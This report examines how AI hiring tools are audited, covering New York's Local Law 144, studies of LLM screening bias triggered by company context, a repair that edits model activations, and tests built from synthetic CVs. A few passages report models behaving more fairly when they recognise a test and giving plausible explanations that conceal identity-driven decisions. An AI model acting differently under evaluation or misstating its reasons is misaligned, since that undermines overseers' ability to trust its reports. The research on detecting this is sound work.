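Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit report published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Employers sometimes replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team had saved it properly. They ended up with 44 reports from 31 organisations. These contained 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one position as one audit. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report.

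Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. This can be consistent with the earlier study by Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, because that figure counts individual ratios rather than audits. The study had 386 ratios from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 70% of the reports would contain at least one such ratio.

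An audit that compares many small groups will produce some low ratios by chance, so the 53% doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. Gerchick's team found that 41% of the sets of comparisons with a low ratio included a non-White group whose rate was less than four-fifths that of a White group. The other 59% showed no clear pattern.

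In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio exceeded 1, which is impossible if auditors always divide by the highest group's rate. The choice of comparison group can decide whether a tool appears to meet the four-fifths rule. Suppose three groups advance at rates of 60%, 50% and 45%. The lowest group's ratio is 0.75 against the first group, which is below the 0.8 threshold, but 0.9 against the second.

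### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. In several, these applicants far outnumbered those whose race and sex were known. The law requires auditors to report how many applicants they left out for this reason, but not to consider how including them might change the result.

Leaving out applicants who didn't state their sex can greatly change the ratio. In a small example, the wholesaler's New York tool screens 240 applicants, 40 of whom didn't state their sex. It advances 50 of the 100 known men and 45 of the 100 known women, so the published ratio is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. If the other 40 were all women and the tool rejected them all, it would have advanced 45 of 140 women, or 32%, and the ratio would be 0.64. If it advanced all 40 instead, it would have advanced 85 of 140 women, or 61%, which is 1.21 times the rate for men.

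Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants of unknown group could change the results of the real audits. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s advanced, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x). They divided these limits by the rate of the most selected group, which they left unchanged, to get the range of possible impact ratios. In audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8.

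That figure is a worst case, since it assigns every unknown applicant to whichever group is being examined. Gerchick and colleagues say this is unlikely in practice. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants were split between groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. In the example, 20 of the 40 would then be women, and if the tool had rejected all 20, the ratio would be 0.75. The milder assumption is doubtful too, because people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it. Both percentages show that many of the published ratios can't rule out a disadvantage to some group, but neither estimates how many tools cause one.

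Part of the problem is easy to fix. The wholesaler doesn't know the sex of the 40 applicants, but it knows how many advanced. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing selection rates for applicants whose details are unknown, along with the range of possible ratios. This would at least show whether a tool rejected most of the people who left the question blank.

### Other employers' applicants, and invented ones

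Three quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of the tool's decisions about real candidates. This is a strength, because such records capture the whole system in use. But the law lets an auditor pool records from several employers and different jobs, as long as they use the same tool. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit, and in theory none of it had to.

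Pooling data across employers can hide a serious problem at one of them. In a hypothetical case, ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine of them advance 50 men and 50 women. The tenth sets a higher cut-off for a job in which women tend to score lower. Its male applicants are stronger than those at the other employers, so it still advances 50 men, but it advances only 25 women. The pooled rates are 50% for men and 47.5% for women, a ratio of 0.95, while the ratio at the tenth employer is 0.5.

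Gerchick and colleagues found signs of shared data, including some identical results, in the audit reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue. The law permits employers to share data, and the overlap may have a harmless cause, but a JetBlue applicant learns little about the company's hiring from results that may describe another employer's applicants. In 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't identify which job the employer used the tool for.

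If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data", which the rules define as any data that isn't historical. About 16% of the reports did so. Test data could come from a sensible trial, such as running a few thousand real CVs through the tool, but at least one audit used applicant scores produced by a random number generator. These scores have no connection with race or sex, so in large groups the ratios are close to 1 whatever the tool does. In another audit, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

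For tools that score candidates, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the audit reports a ratio of 1.0. But if the employer interviews only people who score 7 or higher, and 30 of the men and 15 of the women do, the ratio of interview rates is 0.5. An auditor who knew the cut-off could report both ratios, but the law requires only the first.

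### The Comptroller's review and the changes of 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. One company can account for several of these violations.

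Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the issues concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and the publication of results. Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and did the audits for about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's collection. They add that all 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The check therefore covered only employers that had published something, and couldn't show how many others should have.

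DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working hotline would be of limited use, because rejected applicants can't see whether a tool disadvantaged a group, and often can't tell whether a tool was used at all.

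DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to draw on the city's technology office and to ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, which leaves null compliance largely unaddressed.

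The department has since changed considerably. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

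Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (April 2026) lists a lawsuit over couriers' wages, a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms and a judgment against an employment agency, but no case under Local Law 144. None appears to have become public by early December. The law allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, so the department could make non-compliance expensive.

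### Weak enforcement and weak measurement

Stricter enforcement by DCWP could solve some of these problems. The agency could pursue employers that let their audits lapse. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although some employers may have stopped using their tools. The agency could also insist on the date when an employer first used a tool, which the law requires but 86% of the audits omitted, and question an auditor who used a random number generator.

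Even with perfect enforcement, auditors could pool data, compare scores at the median and leave out applicants of unknown race, and employers could avoid the law by giving the tool slightly less weight. The law and its rules allow these practices, so only new rules can prevent them. Most of the problems in Gerchick's study are of this kind. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and also concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors told them that they had difficulty getting the data they needed, and the law gives auditors no right to access it.

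The law's defenders can reply that all this criticism relies on documents that exist because of the law. Before July 2023, outsiders could rarely see how a named employer's screening tool treated different racial groups. A public dataset now contains 116 sets of figures, many of them unflattering to the companies that posted them. Because the audits were public, the Comptroller could also check DCWP's findings against them and show how much the department had missed. An EU declaration of conformity gives outsiders no comparable figures on selection rates.

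A flawed public ratio is more useful than an unpublished one, provided readers don't take it as proof that the tool is unbiased. Some vendors and auditors have encouraged that mistake. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features weren't "influenced by any biases". One auditor graded tools as pass or fail, and Gerchick's team found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

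Other legislators have borrowed from the law without adopting its audit. Connecticut's new rules for employment tools, which apply from October 2027, instead require notices to applicants and employees (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. Employers therefore have a reason to choose tests that would persuade a judge, but they have no duty to publish them.

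### Auditing a prompted language model

A New York audit could catch some emergent failures in a hiring tool that consists of a language model and a prompt. If the wholesaler's tool advanced far fewer Black applicants than White ones over a year, the ratio would show the gap, provided the audit used the wholesaler's own records and few details were missing. The auditor wouldn't need to know whether the cause was the model, the prompt, the company brochure or some combination.

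The audit's impact ratios would not reveal arbitrary decisions that are unrelated to race or sex. If the model favours whichever CV comes first in a batch, and the order is unrelated to race or sex, each group gains and loses equally and the ratios stay near 1, as they would in a lottery. But if the software sorts the batch by surname, the same preference could produce a racial disparity, because some surnames are more common in some groups. The audit would then show the disparity, but it would not show that shuffling the CVs would fix it.

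Pooling results can also hide failures confined to one job or prompt. Suppose the tool advances 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, and 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for office jobs. The ratio is 0.67 for each job, but 1.0 for both combined, because 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women advance. A bad prompt used for one month of the year could be hidden in the same way as the tenth employer was in the pooled data.

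The first audit must also take place before the employer uses the tool, when there are no records of how the wholesaler's new prompt performs. Records from other employers would cover the same model with different prompts, and so a different configured system. The auditor would need to run old CVs through the wholesaler's template, which the rules on test data neither require nor forbid. The audit then satisfies the law for a year, and its summary doesn't have to identify the version of the tool. Without that information, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits.

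To find failures that don't show up in the total, an auditor would need a log of the job, prompt, model version and batch position for every decision. Selection rates for each job and prompt would reveal the warehouse problem. Resubmitting the same CVs in a different order would reveal the preference for the first CV, and that test needs no data on race or sex.

But splitting the data leaves small samples, which would give the auditor many false alarms to investigate. An employer with 2,000 applications a year for 20 different jobs has about 100 per job, perhaps 50 from men and 50 from women. Even if the tool treats both equally and advances about half, a gap of ten points or more will appear by chance in roughly a third of the jobs. Paired tests, which Local Law 144 doesn't require, work better here because an auditor can run as many CVs as necessary through each prompt.

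## Hiring tests whose results change when company details are added

A paired test can miss discrimination if its prompt is simpler than the one the employer will use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran CVs through seven language models, first with a plain prompt and then with one that added a company's name, office locations and a description of its culture. The models recommended Black and White candidates for interview at almost the same rate with the plain prompt, but all seven favoured Black candidates when the prompt included the company details, one of them by nearly 12 percentage points.

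### The plain test

The test used a little over a hundred real CVs from people in information technology. The model received each CV under Black and White names, male and female, with nothing else changed. It had to answer yes or no on whether to offer an interview.

Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another prohibited both favouring and penalising disadvantaged groups, and warned of legal consequences. A third told the model to check for hidden assumptions, and the fourth and longest was a short essay on equal treatment. Karvonen and Marks ran all four and averaged the results.

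On average, the interview rates of Black and White candidates differed by less than two percentage points in every model. Earlier studies had also found that such instructions were enough, so an employer who did no further testing could reasonably have started using the tool. But the averages hide a larger gap between women and men. Even with the plain prompt, GPT-4o recommended 86.9% of the women and 80.2% of the men under the third instruction.

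### Adding the company

In the main follow-up, the prompt explained that the job was a mid-level IT role at Meta, in San Francisco, Palo Alto or Seattle, and included the culture text from Meta's public careers page. The text has headings such as "Move fast" and "Build awesome things", and tells the model nothing about the candidate. The instructions against bias stayed in place. (The experiment doesn't show how Meta itself hires.)

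The table gives averages over the four instructions, calculated from Karvonen and Marks's published results. The gap is the interview rate of Black candidates minus that of White candidates, in percentage points.

| Model | Interview rate, plain | Gap, plain | Interview rate, with Meta's details | Gap, with Meta's details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 1.9 | 40% | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | −0.7 | 53% | 10.3 |
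| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84% | 1.1 | 68% | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 0.5 | 49% | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 1.1 | 59% | 6.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 0.5 | 83% | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 0.5 | 80% | 2.1 |

When Meta's details were added, all 28 combinations of seven models and four instructions favoured Black candidates, a pattern that random variation would not produce. The models also tended to favour women over men, usually by a smaller margin.

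The size of the gap depended heavily on which instruction the prompt contained. For GPT-4o, it was 1.3 points with the legal reminder and 9.6 points with the instruction about hidden assumptions. An employer who used the legal reminder could have tested GPT-4o with the full company text and found almost no gap.

The format of the answer also affected the gap. When the researchers asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision, the gap disappeared for Gemini and shrank to 3.9 points for GPT-4o. They then added a rule that only candidates in roughly the top 10% should get an interview, and the gap rose to 7.4 points for Gemini and 4.6 for GPT-4o. Claude's gap also grew under this rule, but the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for these runs because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

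A gap that is small in percentage points can be large in relative terms. Under the strict rule and the third instruction, GPT-4o recommended 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of White ones, a gap of 6.3 points but an impact ratio of 0.5. In the Mistral runs with the legal reminder, the rates were 44.1% and 29.7%, a ratio of 0.67. Both ratios are well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

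### Did the company text cause the bias or expose it?

Karvonen and Marks conclude that realistic details induce bias. The results in the table have a second possible explanation. The company details also made every model stricter, and a high recommendation rate limits how large a gap between groups can appear. Mistral recommended 87% of candidates in the plain test and only 40% with Meta's text. If a model recommends 95% of all candidates from two equally large groups, the gap can't exceed ten points, because the widest possible split is 100% and 90%.

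Suppose the wholesaler's model adds half a point to the rating of every CV with a woman's name, and the cut-off is 7. A CV that deserves a 9 passes under either name, so the bonus only changes the outcome for CVs that deserve between 6.5 and 7. If nearly all the test CVs are far above the cut-off, a paired test will find no difference in who passes. Once the job becomes more demanding and the ratings drop, many more CVs fall into that range, and the same half point changes whether those candidates get an interview.

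Strictness probably explains only part of the gap. With Meta's text and a request for reasoning, GPT-4o recommended about 80% of candidates, slightly more than in the plain test, yet the gap was 3.9 points instead of 1.1. The answer format also changed, so this comparison is confounded too. Running a plain prompt with a strict cut-off would separate the two explanations, but the published results don't include that test. It would be easy to run, and an assessor should want it because a strict cut-off is much easier to standardise than a thousand companies' culture pages.

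### The direction of the bias

Field experiments with human recruiters have often found discrimination against Black applicants, so the models' bias in their favor may be surprising. The language about diversity on Meta's careers page was an obvious possible cause, so Karvonen and Marks deleted it and ran the closed models again. The bias stayed about the same size. It also appeared with text from General Motors and from Palantir.

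The pattern extends beyond these seven models. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) covers 20 models trained to follow instructions and nine that had received only their initial training on text. The instruction-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White ones. The other nine favored the same groups, but less strongly. This suggests that the later training, which developers also use to make models behave well, strengthens the preference. However, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that the direction of the preference reversed between older and newer models.

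The direction of the preference makes little difference for a conformity check, because employment law generally forbids preferring candidates by race or sex, whichever group benefits. One of the four instructions given to the models stated this rule.

### Removing the names

An employer might try to solve the problem by deleting names and pronouns. Karvonen and Marks tested this with four open models, which anyone can download and run. They removed the names from the CVs and added one line describing the candidate as an active member of a college's alumni tech network. The college was Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, in half of the runs, and Georgetown or Emory, whose students are mostly White, in the rest. They chose colleges of similar standing in the same regions.

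With Meta's text in the prompt, all four models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. The average gap was 7.6 points for both Mistral and Gemma-3 12B, and between two and three points for the other two.

A college also signals prestige and social background, so the models may have reacted to those rather than to race, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge. Their best evidence that race mattered is that the repair described below, which they derived from unrelated texts about Black and White people, removed most of the gap. Other evidence also suggests that deleting names is a weak safeguard. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of 620 CVs and nine open models, reports that demographic information remains in anonymised CVs. The models detected prominent cues perfectly and differed from one another only on faint ones.

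### Reading the model's reasons

In these experiments, asking the model to explain its decision would not have helped a recruiter detect bias. Karvonen and Marks looked for references to race or gender in the models' stated reasoning from the runs with biased outcomes, and also had GPT-4o review it, but found none.

Claude 4 Sonnet can reason at length before it answers. In one setting, it recommended Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision on 63 CVs changed with the candidate's identity. Its reasoning for those CVs never mentioned race or gender.

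In one of the pairs, the CV described a long IT career in the military. Under the name Tamika Williams, the model called the technical skills transferable and recommended an interview. It rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker, citing the military background and the lack of experience at a modern tech company. Either explanation would satisfy a recruiter who saw only that one. The problem is visible only when the two are compared, and in real hiring there is no second version to compare. Loan decisions raise the same difficulty.

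An assessor should give little weight to a model's sensible explanations, however many are on file. They are evidence that the model can justify its decisions, but it may have made them for other reasons.

### A repair inside the model

Since instructions had proved unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the model from using race and gender at all. Each layer of a language model turns every word or word fragment in a text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, meaning that a particular weighted sum of them is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing, which finds one direction for race and another for gender, then gives every text the same neutral value along each direction.

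1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about Black people and about White people, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number by its usual spread, so that numbers which vary a lot anyway don't dominate, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Measure where the two group averages lie along u, and take the midpoint, b.
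4. When the model reads a real CV, take each list of activations v, measure its position along u, and move it to b. The formula is v′ = v − (v·u − b)u, where v·u is the position along u.

Suppose the White average along u is 2 and the Black average is 6, so the midpoint b is 4. A CV at 5.5 moves down by 1.5 and a CV at 2.3 moves up by 1.7, so both end at 4. Everything in the activations that is unrelated to u stays the same. A cruder version sets the position to zero instead of the midpoint. It worked on two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

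The repair worked well on average. Across the four open models, it usually brought the gap below one point and always below 2.5, including in the test with colleges. This is impressive because the directions came from invented scenarios but the test used real CVs. An earlier attempt on two small models only about halved the bias and carried over poorly from one prompt template to another.

The average again understates the gaps under individual instructions. After the repair, Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another. These gaps largely cancel, so the average over the four instructions is only 0.7 points. An employer uses one instruction, so it gets that instruction's gap, not the average.

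Most models lost little general ability. Karvonen and Marks measured this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Mistral lost 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B 0.5, Gemma-3 27B 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B 3.7.

The repair had a larger side effect on CV screening, which MMLU doesn't measure. With Meta's text, Gemma-3 12B had recommended 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black ones. After the repair it recommended 67% overall, more than it had for either group before. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of the bias, but equalising the two groups' rates shouldn't raise both above the higher one. The repair seems to have made this model more lenient in general. An employer who applied it would have a fairer tool with a different pass rate, and would need to check again whether the tool picks suitable people.

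A firm that rents a closed model can't use the repair, because the firm can only exchange text with the model, and the repair has to change the activations at every layer and every word. Karvonen and Marks could therefore apply it only to the open models, although the closed ones had shown similar bias. The wholesaler could run an open model on its own machines, but a personnel department rarely has the expertise. It could also ask its supplier to make the repair. The EU AI Act requires suppliers to provide some help, but that doesn't appear to include altering the model for a customer.

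### The wider evaluation gap

The evaluation gap affects general models well beyond hiring. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, gives three reasons for it. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are supposed to, for instance because a model can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. Good benchmark scores also don't reliably predict behaviour in use. And models have so many uses that nobody can anticipate every way they might fail.

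Their example of the second problem resembles the hiring result. When researchers trained language models to sound warm, the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but their benchmark scores barely changed. The errors included endorsing false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. Bengio and colleagues left bias out of this edition, so they don't discuss hiring. The experiment by Karvonen and Marks fits their second reason, but it compares a plain test with a more realistic one, and neither measures a tool in actual use. Results in real hiring could be very different, and nobody knows in which direction.

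*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI website that gives its authors' own views, recommends testing throughout a system's life and fitting the tests to the context and to each company's role. Dividing the work by role makes sense in hiring, because the model's developer can run paired tests on thousands of CVs but has never seen the wholesaler's company brochure. The wholesaler needs only a modest number of CVs to test how adding the brochure changes the results.

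Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common. Some evidence for this effect comes from charity tasks. When models divided $10,000 among people asking for aid, *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found racial gaps of $121 in disguised tests and $36 in obvious ones. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that telling models about the evaluation greatly reduced bias in a donation task. Nobody appears to have shown the effect in hiring or lending, or tested for it in grading. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) looked for it in hiring and lending with five recent models. The models identified a fairness test 89% of the time when identical applications appeared side by side and never when they appeared singly, but disguising the test revealed no hidden bias.

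### Do the results hold for newer models?

The models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and employers now have much better ones. Several 2026 studies found little bias in these newer models. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no name bias in four models. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to their five models and found no demographic difference that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) found that candidates with names suggesting White men scored lowest in some hiring tests, but the effect was smaller than the variation between repeated calls.

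In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) tested two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 572 CVs. The models scored each CV against a job description on seven fixed criteria. Gender, ethnicity and origin had no significant effect on either model's scores or ranks. But when the researchers ran identical CVs seven times, an average run left out 30% of the CVs on Luna's usual top-five shortlists and 18% of those on Sol's. The researchers warn that variation of this size can hide a real bias. It is also a problem for an applicant who would have got an interview on a different run.

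These results are reassuring about names, but they don't overturn Karvonen and Marks's finding. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, Morla and colleagues used short invented profiles, and Ul Haq and colleagues supplied a job description and a scoring guide. None of the three studies added a company's culture text, and the 2025 models had also looked fair without it.

On the other hand, the newer tests are more realistic in one respect. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that their prompts mostly lacked a detailed job description, which any real employer would include. A list of required skills gives a model relevant criteria and may make a name less likely to affect the decision. The 12-point gap may well be out of date. Someone could easily check this by running the old prompts on the new models, since the researchers published the prompts and the code.

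### What an assessor could ask for

A check before release could have caught this failure. The wholesaler knows its company text, its template and roughly how many applicants it can interview. An assessor could ask for paired tests that use exactly these. Since 2025, a provider could hardly claim that problems caused by pasting in a company description were unforeseeable.

The test needs enough pairs of CVs to distinguish bias from chance. Suppose the name changes the decision in 8% of pairs, 6% in favour of women and 2% in favour of men, a net gap of four points. With 100 pairs, the standard error of that gap is about 2.8 points, so the gap could easily be chance. With 300 pairs, it is about 1.6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. If the wholesaler tests ten combinations of company text, instruction and strictness, with 300 CVs under two names and three runs each, it needs 18,000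 requests. Most firms can afford this. The repeated runs show how much the decisions vary when the input stays the same.

The assessor should also ask for each combination's result separately, because an average over instructions can hide the result for the one the employer uses. The test CVs should include many borderline candidates. The wholesaler's original test used 300 clearly qualified applicants, and a modest preference for one group would rarely have changed those decisions.

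New York's audit could easily miss this failure. For example, an unbiased tool might advance 50% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants because their experience differs, giving an impact ratio of 0.8. A hidden preference that raised the Black applicants' rate by ten percentage points would bring the ratio to 1.0. The bias would improve the audit result, while a paired test would detect it.

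Even a good paired test covers only the attributes somebody thought to vary. Karvonen and Marks tested two racial groups and two genders, but not age, pregnancy or disability. That omission could matter, because the instruction-trained models that favoured women and Black candidates in the 2026 study selected disabled candidates 6% less often. The wholesaler would also have to repeat the test if it rewrote its company description or decided to interview half as many people.

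If the model had rejected both Tamika Williams and Todd Baker, the pair would have passed the test, even if the CV they shared was the best one submitted.

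## Résumé tests with a known right answer

Swapping the names on a CV can show whether a screener treats two people alike, but not whether it picks the better of two candidates. Testing the latter requires pairs of CVs in which one candidate is clearly better qualified. Employers' records are a poor source of such pairs because employers learn how the people they hire perform, but not how the people they reject would have performed. Recruiters' ratings are also a weak standard because recruiters make mistakes and have biases.

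Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided both problems by choosing each CV's qualifications in advance and having language models write the CVs, so the researchers knew which candidate was better.

### Building the pairs

1. Take a real job advertisement and list its required and its preferred qualifications.
2. Have a language model write a base CV that meets every requirement and offers nothing more.
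3. Make a weaker version by removing one, two or three of the requirements, and a stronger version by adding one, two or three of the preferred qualifications.
4. For equal pairs, reword the base CV without changing its qualifications. Then give the two versions names, or professional awards, that suggest a different race or sex.

Castleman and colleagues did this for 186 advertisements, mostly for technology companies, and produced 6,809 pairs. Nine models read each pair with the job description and answered "first", "second" or "abstain". Because the advertisements were recent and the CVs new, the test cases couldn't have been in the models' training data. A single employer can also use the method. The wholesaler, for example, could take its own advertisement for a warehouse supervisor and add a forklift licence to one of two otherwise equivalent CVs.

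### Two kinds of validity

Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the model picks the better candidate. Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it declines to choose:

criterion validity = (1/|S|) × Σ 1[P(c⁺, c⁻) = c⁺]

discriminant validity = (1/|E|) × Σ 1[P(a, b) = abstain]

Here S is the set of unequal pairs, c⁺ and c⁻ are the better and worse CVs, E is the set of equal pairs, and P is the model's answer. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a model picks the better CV in 180 of 200 unequal pairs, its criterion validity is 0.90, whether it abstains or picks the worse CV in the other 20.

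The two numbers are only informative together. A model that always abstains has a perfect discriminant validity of 1 but a criterion validity of 0. A model that always picks the first CV gets about 0.5 and 0.

The table shows the results for the CVs that Claude wrote, which were slightly harder than Gemini's. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

| Model | Picked the better CV, one qualification apart | Picked the better CV, three apart | Abstained on equal CVs |
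|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 96% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73% | 95% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66% | 91% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 73% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 86% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 76% | 96% |

Newer and larger models performed better, but all nine did worse on small differences than on large ones. Small differences are probably common near an employer's cut-off, where the decision matters most.

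Abstentions made up 94% of Llama 3.3 70B's errors and 93% of the median model's, which helps explain why Llama 3.3 70B seems to do worse than a coin toss when the CVs are one qualification apart. Claude Sonnet 4 failed on 13% of these closest pairs. If its usual split of errors applies there, it picked the worse candidate in about 1% of those pairs. The same calculation gives about 23% for Llama 3.1 8B, which seldom abstained.

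How much an abstention harms an applicant therefore depends on the surrounding software. If the program forwards both CVs to a recruiter, the applicant loses nothing. If the program treats anything other than a clear choice as a rejection, it rejects both candidates, including the better one.

Many hiring systems don't let the model abstain. Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose between equally qualified candidates, where an unbiased model should pick each group about half the time. GPT-5 came close, but several others picked White men least often, including Claude Sonnet 4, which was the best at finding the stronger CV. So a tool can be good at recognising qualifications and still favour candidates by race or sex when their qualifications are equal.

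The paper's appendix reports the opposite racial pattern for software engineers when models are allowed to abstain, but its figures by race are identical to its figures by sex for all nine models, which looks like a copying error.

### How certain is the right answer?

The method can rank two candidates only when one has all the other's qualifications and at least one more. It gives no right answer for choosing between a supervisor with a forklift licence and one with ten more years of experience, and most real choices are like that. Failing such a test is therefore a bad sign, but a model that passes may still choose badly between real candidates.

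Even within these limits, the "right" answer is sometimes debatable. In one pair, the added qualification was a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". One CV listed a degree and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models abstained. Abstaining counts as an error in this test, but a recruiter might reasonably judge the second candidate's experience to be enough.

Roy and colleagues, whose name tests appeared in the previous section, built their CVs by the same method and asked 15 specialists to check the ordering. The specialists agreed with the intended order in only about 80% of 186 judgements, even though the form highlighted the edited passages. The test can still be useful, because the disagreement may concern only a few weak qualifications. But an assessor shouldn't fail a tool for scoring 93% instead of 96% until people who know the job have looked at the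 pairs it got wrong.

Invented CVs also tend to be tidier than real ones. When Castleman and colleagues started from anonymised CVs that people had posted on Reddit, criterion validity fell by 0.09 on average, mostly because the models abstained more. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 0.72 to 0.43, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's was about the same on invented CVs (0.89) and real ones (0.90).

The alternative is to treat past hiring decisions as the right answer. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 10,000 real applications, counting candidates as successful if, for example, they reached an on-site interview or got an offer. The best general model scored a successful candidate higher than an unsuccessful one 77% of the time. A purpose-built classifier from Eightfold, which employs all the paper's authors,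 did so 85% of the time.

The data are realistic, but the standard is recruiters' decisions rather than job performance. If those recruiters had seen the classifier's scores before choosing whom to interview, the comparison would also favour the classifier. An assessor could use both kinds of test, since invented pairs show whether a tool detects a particular qualification and real records show whether it works on ordinary CVs.

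### Scores, pass/fail answers and checklists

A tool may identify the better candidate under one answer format but not under another. Roy and colleagues tested this on 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India, in fields from software to surgery. Each job had one base CV and 14 variants, made by removing up to three requirements or adding up to three preferred qualifications.

Four recent open models judged the CVs in six formats. In four formats, the model took one CV at a time and shortlisted or rejected it, graded it from 1 to 5, scored it from 0 to 100, or completed a checklist of its qualifications. In the other two, the model chose between two CVs or ranked four.

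The table gives the number of jobs, out of 14, for which a model judged the CV less favourably after one or three required qualifications were removed. For pass/fail answers, this means the model shortlisted the CV less often over repeated calls. For scores, it means the average score fell.

| Model | Pass/fail, one removed | Score, one removed | Pass/fail, three removed | Score, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
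| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 11 | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 14 | 11 | 14 |

The comparison somewhat favours scores, because a one-point drop counts as a response, while a pass/fail answer changes only when the candidate crosses the line. But the base CVs met the requirements without exceeding them, so a strict screener should reject a candidate who no longer meets three of them. Nemotron became less likely to shortlist the weakened CV for only two of the 14 jobs.

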